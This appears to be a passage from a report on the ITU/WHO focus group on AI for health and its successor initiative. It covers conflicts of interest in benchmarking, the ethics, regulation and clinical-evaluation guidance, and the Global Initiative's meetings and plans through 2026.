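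A study by Babylon's own staff shows why an outside test was still necessary. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) tested the company's system against seven doctors on 100 written cases. By an outside judge's standard, the system's triage advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors. But some of the people playing the patients worked for Babylon, as did two of the three judges who rated the lists of possible diagnoses.

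One of those in-house judges found only 52% of the system's lists acceptable, a lower share than for any of the doctors. The researchers then adjusted the system to give shorter lists and repeated the test, and the ratings improved. Baker and colleagues disclosed this and said they had joined FG-AI4H to help develop a fair common test. Still, a company that runs its own test can try different settings until it gets a better result.

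Letting companies design the shared test moves the conflict of interest to an earlier stage, because they help choose the task, the cases and the scores. Competitors have a reason to object to a test that favours one of them, but they all benefit from a lenient one. The symptom group was also leaning towards letting companies opt out of publishing their results, which would have allowed a company to withhold a poor score.

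As safeguards, the focus group made decisions by consensus, and the symptom group's document includes an annex for declaring conflicts of interest, though declaring a conflict does not stop a member from shaping the test. The symptom group also decided that no member should see the real test cases in advance. This meant members could not check the cases' quality, so the group began writing instructions for doctors elsewhere to produce and review cases.

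ITU also points to oversight by independent working groups on clinical evaluation and regulation. But these were not fully separate from the topic groups, since Shubhanan Upadhyay of Ada contributed to the symptom group's document and was one of three editors of DEL 7.4, the clinical evaluation guidance.

At the final meeting, the symptom group's drivers acknowledged in their slides that the industry could specify and prepare a benchmark but "must not run it". The central problem was that they had always needed a neutral organization to collect the cases and carry out the test, and after more than four years they still did not have one.

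## The guidance documents and the successor initiative

While the topic groups were still looking for someone to run their tests, the working groups finished guidance that did not need a test host. Three of the documents cover questions that a government or hospital faces before it uses medical AI: whether the system is ethical, how to regulate it, and whether it helps patients. None is binding, and ITU states in the same note at the front of each that mandatory provisions are outside the document's scope.

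### Ethics

WHO published the ethics guidance, DEL 1, in 2021, and the focus group approved it as a deliverable in June 2022. Andreas Reis and Sameer Pujari of WHO led the work, with a panel of 21 outside experts. Industry also had some input. According to ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), Henry Hoffmann of Ada Health was one of the reviewers, and staff of Google and Tencent spoke at expert meetings, as did Wiegand.

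The document sets out six principles for governments, companies, developers and civil society:

- protect human autonomy;
- promote human well-being, safety and the public interest;
- ensure that AI is transparent, explainable and intelligible;
- foster responsibility and accountability;
- ensure inclusiveness and equity;
- promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

Few people would object to any of these. The annex is more practical because it has separate advice for developers, health ministries and hospitals. It advises hospitals, for example, to ask whether they need the technology and whether it suits the setting. The main text also discusses real cases, including skin-cancer software that left out people of colour and a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in Argentina.

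The campaign group Privacy International reviewed a draft at WHO's request and then published an assessment of the final text, *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*. The group praised the attention to human rights, biased data and the power of large technology companies. Its main criticism was that WHO had not questioned the assumption that AI makes health systems more efficient, for which there was little evidence. It wanted a human rights impact assessment for every use of AI in health care, and regulators prepared to ban some uses. It also warned that governments often buy AI systems they cannot oversee or modify, and that ethical guidance is no substitute for effectively enforced laws.

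The first criticism is fair, although WHO included a section on deciding whether to use AI at all. But a hospital can decide carefully about one product without anyone having shown that such products save money or time overall. On enforcement, WHO cannot pass national laws. It can at most help governments write them, which the focus group's successor later set out to do.

WHO has continued to add to its ethics guidance. By March 2025 it had produced documents on language models and on AI in drug development, and nearly 30,000 people had taken its online course. In September 2026, WHO (2026) published recommendations on the ethical review of health research that involves AI.

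### Regulation

The focus group approved DEL 2 in September 2022, and WHO published its own version the following year. ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022) describes itself as an overview, "not intended as guidance or as a regulatory framework or policy". This caution may reflect the involvement of government officials, who could compare practices but could not commit their governments. M. Khair ElZarrad of the US Food and Drug Administration led the work on documentation, and the contributors included officials from agencies in Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, India and Saudi Arabia.

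Most of the considerations concern developers. They should record a system's medical purpose in advance, along with the data and measures they choose, so that others can trace how they built it. They should then test it on independent data that represent the intended patients and setting. The evidence should match the risk. A randomized trial may be appropriate for the most dangerous tools, while a study in everyday use, with a suitable comparison, may be enough for others. A period of closer monitoring should follow release.

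The working group also covered data quality, privacy law and cooperation between regulators and developers. In almost every case it wrote only that people "should consider" a step. A regulator can use the group's document as a list of topics to cover, but has to decide for itself what counts as enough evidence.

### Clinical evaluation

DEL 7.4, approved in March 2023, goes into more detail about evidence. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) is mainly for researchers, clinicians and policymakers, and divides evaluation into four phases:

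1. **Purpose and suitability.** Developers define the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits and the possible harms. They also test the system with users and document its security and its ability to work with other software.
2. **Algorithmic validation.** They describe the model and its data, then report its performance on their own data and on independent data. They compare it with current care and, where relevant, with other AI systems.
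3. **Clinical validation.** Researchers study the system in clinical use, with a relevant comparison, a meaningful outcome and precautions against bias.
4. **Deployment and monitoring.** Users keep measuring safety and effectiveness, and investigate errors to find their causes.

Ethical and economic evaluation run through all four phases, and an annex turns the advice into a checklist.

The contest that Wiegand proposed in 2018 would supply only part of the second phase. A program that detects diabetic eye disease almost perfectly in stored photographs would do little good at a clinic whose patients cannot get an appointment with an eye specialist. A clinical study that measured how many patients received treatment or kept their sight would reveal this problem, unlike a benchmark on stored images.

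### What became of the 36 documents

The focus group submitted its 36 completed documents to Study Group 16, now Study Group 21, to help it develop technical standards. It is unclear whether any of them has led to a Recommendation. ITU (2025) lists a paper titled "ITU Focus Group AI4H deliverables" that the United Kingdom sent to Study Group 21 in June 2025.

One Recommendation, F.780.2, appears in the plans of the successor body, the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H). GI-AI4H's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* lists it as an example of ITU's technical specifications. But past focus group deliverables are a separate item in the same list, so the inclusion of F.780.2 is not evidence that a deliverable became a standard.

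The study group could not make the documents binding by citing them, because under ITU's note a Recommendation may refer to them only in its bibliography. Someone would have to turn the advice into precise requirements before it could become binding, and a text like DEL 2 contains very few.

WHO's publication of the work probably did more to spread it. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) treats the 2021 ethics guidance and the 2023 text on regulation as two of three publications that shape WHO's policy on health AI.

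There is much less evidence that regulators have applied the guidance. GI-AI4H's (2025) report on a meeting in Singapore describes long discussions of national regulation but mentions no agency that had built DEL 2 into its procedures. One participant said it had taken years of advocacy to bring international guidelines into Malaysia's national system. Another described research guidelines and a draft certification process in Qatar, but the report records no link between these and the focus group's documents. Regulators may well have used DEL 2 informally, since so many of them worked on it, but that is hard to trace.

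### A permanent body

ITU, WHO and WIPO launched the Global Initiative on 5 July 2023, during ITU's AI for Good Summit. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* says that growing interest in AI had shown the need for a long-term institution. ITU says that assembling the experts and defining the problems had taken a long time, and that the agencies did not want to lose that momentum.

WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, brought expertise that the focus group had largely lacked. Developers need to know who owns a model trained on hospital records, what they can patent, and how to license the product in poorer countries. Hospitals need to know what a company may do with their data. These questions also affect benchmarking, because hospitals and developers will not hand over data or software without terms for its use.

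The three agencies have more control over the successor initiative than ITU and WHO had over the focus group, where participants decided by consensus. A steering committee of nine, three from each agency, makes the final decisions and meets at least twice a year. Below it are a joint secretariat and a technical advisory group, which operates through working groups, topic groups and "facilitation groups". The agencies also check applicants to the working groups for conflicts of interest.

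ITU divides the initiative's work into three parts. "Enable" covers guidance and standards, "facilitate" covers shared knowledge and pooled funding, and "implement" covers helping countries use AI on a large scale, starting with 12 to 18 of them. The last part goes considerably beyond the focus group's original aim of telling buyers which systems worked, since the new body also intends to help them install the systems.

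### A slow start and a smaller role for Wiegand

The initiative has held three full meetings:

| Place | Date | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | October–November 2023 | Nearly 400, 42% of them online | 42 |
| Singapore | March 2025 | 151, of whom 111 online | 47, by the participant list |
| Hangzhou | September 2026 | More than 700 | 41 |

In Riyadh, participants proposed interim chairs for the working groups and for the 15 topic groups that had finished their documents. They also agreed to hold meetings in Singapore, Geneva and Melbourne in 2024. The three agencies had not yet signed a formal agreement, so on 6 December 2023 the team managing the transition put all these plans on hold until they did. The Singapore meeting took place a year late. WHO calls the meetings annual, although the gaps between them were about 16 and 18 months. By comparison, the focus group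 had met roughly every three months.

The delay also left Wiegand's position unsettled. The Riyadh meeting had named him interim co-chair of the whole initiative and left the other seat open, but the team suspended the appointments before the steering committee could confirm them. ITU's later description of the structure mentions no overall chair. At the Singapore workshop, Simão Campos of ITU, Pujari of WHO and Siddhartha Prakash of WIPO spoke for the initiative. Wiegand is on the participant list, but GI-AI4H does not record a talk by him.

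Fraunhofer HHI kept a clearer role in evaluation. Eva Weicken presented the evaluation group's plans in Singapore with Kassandra Karpathakis of the Gates Foundation, who had also helped write DEL 7.4. Weicken, Wiegand and Wenzel contributed to the focus group's final report, which ITU published that year.

### What the new working groups planned

The evaluation group had just re-formed when it met in Singapore. Its members decided to organize their advice around needs, such as triage or remote monitoring, instead of technologies, such as chatbots. They wanted to help health ministries judge whether a tool was ready for use, achieved its purpose and was worth the money. They also planned methods for language models, which the focus group had left out, but they ruled out certifying or evaluating particular products. This was a retreat from the original plan for an official platform to score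 each system.

The regulation group, by contrast, had become more ambitious. Prathiba Singh, a judge of the Delhi High Court, led the drafting of a template law that countries could adapt, based on a study of more than 60 jurisdictions. The law was to cover liability, privacy, technical standards and incentives for innovation. Other members were testing a method for comparing national rules. Participants even discussed a treaty under which countries would recognise one another's approvals of health AI, though they accepted that this was a distant goal.

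Luis Oala and Marc Lecoultre, who had both worked on the focus group's technical side, presented the data group's plans. They wanted to adapt Croissant to health data. Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. The data would stay on their owners' servers, and a central index would list what was available. Later, a shared protocol would record where the data came from and what users were allowed to do with them. The final step would be to test AI models across institutions in different countries.

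Six topic groups reported progress, and several of their results were impressive. Accuracy in two of the reports is given as an AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

- Rose Nakasi's team in Uganda had built an adapter that attaches a smartphone to an ordinary microscope. Its models for detecting malaria scored between 0.97 and 1.00.
- Alexandre Chiavegatto Filho of the University of São Paulo presented a model that predicts the death of newborns from five routine facts, such as birth weight and the mother's age. It scored 0.91, and the 5% of births it rated most dangerous included over 90% of the deaths.
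- Johan Lundin described cervical cancer screening in Kenya and Tanzania that found 96–100% of cases.

These teams reported on systems they had developed or studied themselves, so the results do not replace the independent comparison the focus group had wanted. Chiavegatto Filho also pointed out that models trained in large cities did much worse in rural areas. His group found that training on data from several countries gave better results than training on data from one. Nakasi's group planned to set up a common malaria benchmark on Codabench, an online platform for such tests.

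Money remained a problem. The data group relied on volunteers and donated work, and WHO was looking for funds to include people who could not pay their own way.

### Hangzhou and the first results

WHO reported on the third meeting in a release dated 7 December 2026, reproduced in WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026). Three Chinese institutions hosted the meeting, including CAICT, the academy that had supplied one of the focus group's vice-chairs. Participants visited hospitals and community health centres, and a Chinese official said AI was helping general practitioners make diagnoses in more than 900 counties.

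Before the meeting, the three agencies used WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies* to request short accounts of AI already in use in health services, with lessons that others could apply. They received 121 submissions covering more than 80 countries and chose six to present. The response shows that health services are using AI widely, but the entries were case studies, not results from a shared test. WHO's main lesson from them was that AI is useful only when the health system can act on its output with timely diagnosis, referral and treatment.

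The initiative had finished some of what it planned in Singapore, but much of the work was continuing:

| Plan in March 2025 | Position in WHO's and WIPO's latest accounts |
|---|---|
| Technical brief on AI in traditional medicine | Published in 2025 |
| Guidance on intellectual property | Launched in July 2026 |
| Draft template law by June 2025 | Not mentioned; tools for regulators are a priority for 2026–27 |
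| Evaluation toolkit, with guides due in 2025 | "Integrated" evaluation guidance is a priority for 2026–27 |
| Croissant format for health data by mid-2025 | Standards for describing and exchanging data are a priority for 2026–27 |

The guide on intellectual property, *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP*, is the initiative's most substantial joint publication so far. According to WIPO, it contains a chart of the decisions a developer faces at each stage, from the first idea to worldwide sales, along with advice on commercialization and health data and case studies from companies. Inventors had asked for such help in Singapore, where several said they had understood patents and licensing too late. Other speakers there worried that strong intellectual property rights could keep products from poorer countries or slow data sharing in a pandemic. The guide is meant to serve both groups by protecting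 inventions while ensuring that they reach patients everywhere.

It came out when health budgets were tight. At an AI for Good summit panel that July, John Fairhurst of the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, said that countries were looking for efficiencies, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. Privacy International had questioned the evidence for such savings five years earlier. The planned evaluation guidance could help ministries judge whether AI saves money if it shows them how to measure costs as well as accuracy.

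The initiative has also returned to benchmarking, with a new challenge that explores how to evaluate AI models on real patient data without moving sensitive information out of the participating institutions. This approach resembles the federated option in DEL 7. WHO's release gives no results and does not identify the medical task, the hospitals, or who will choose the measures and publish the scores.
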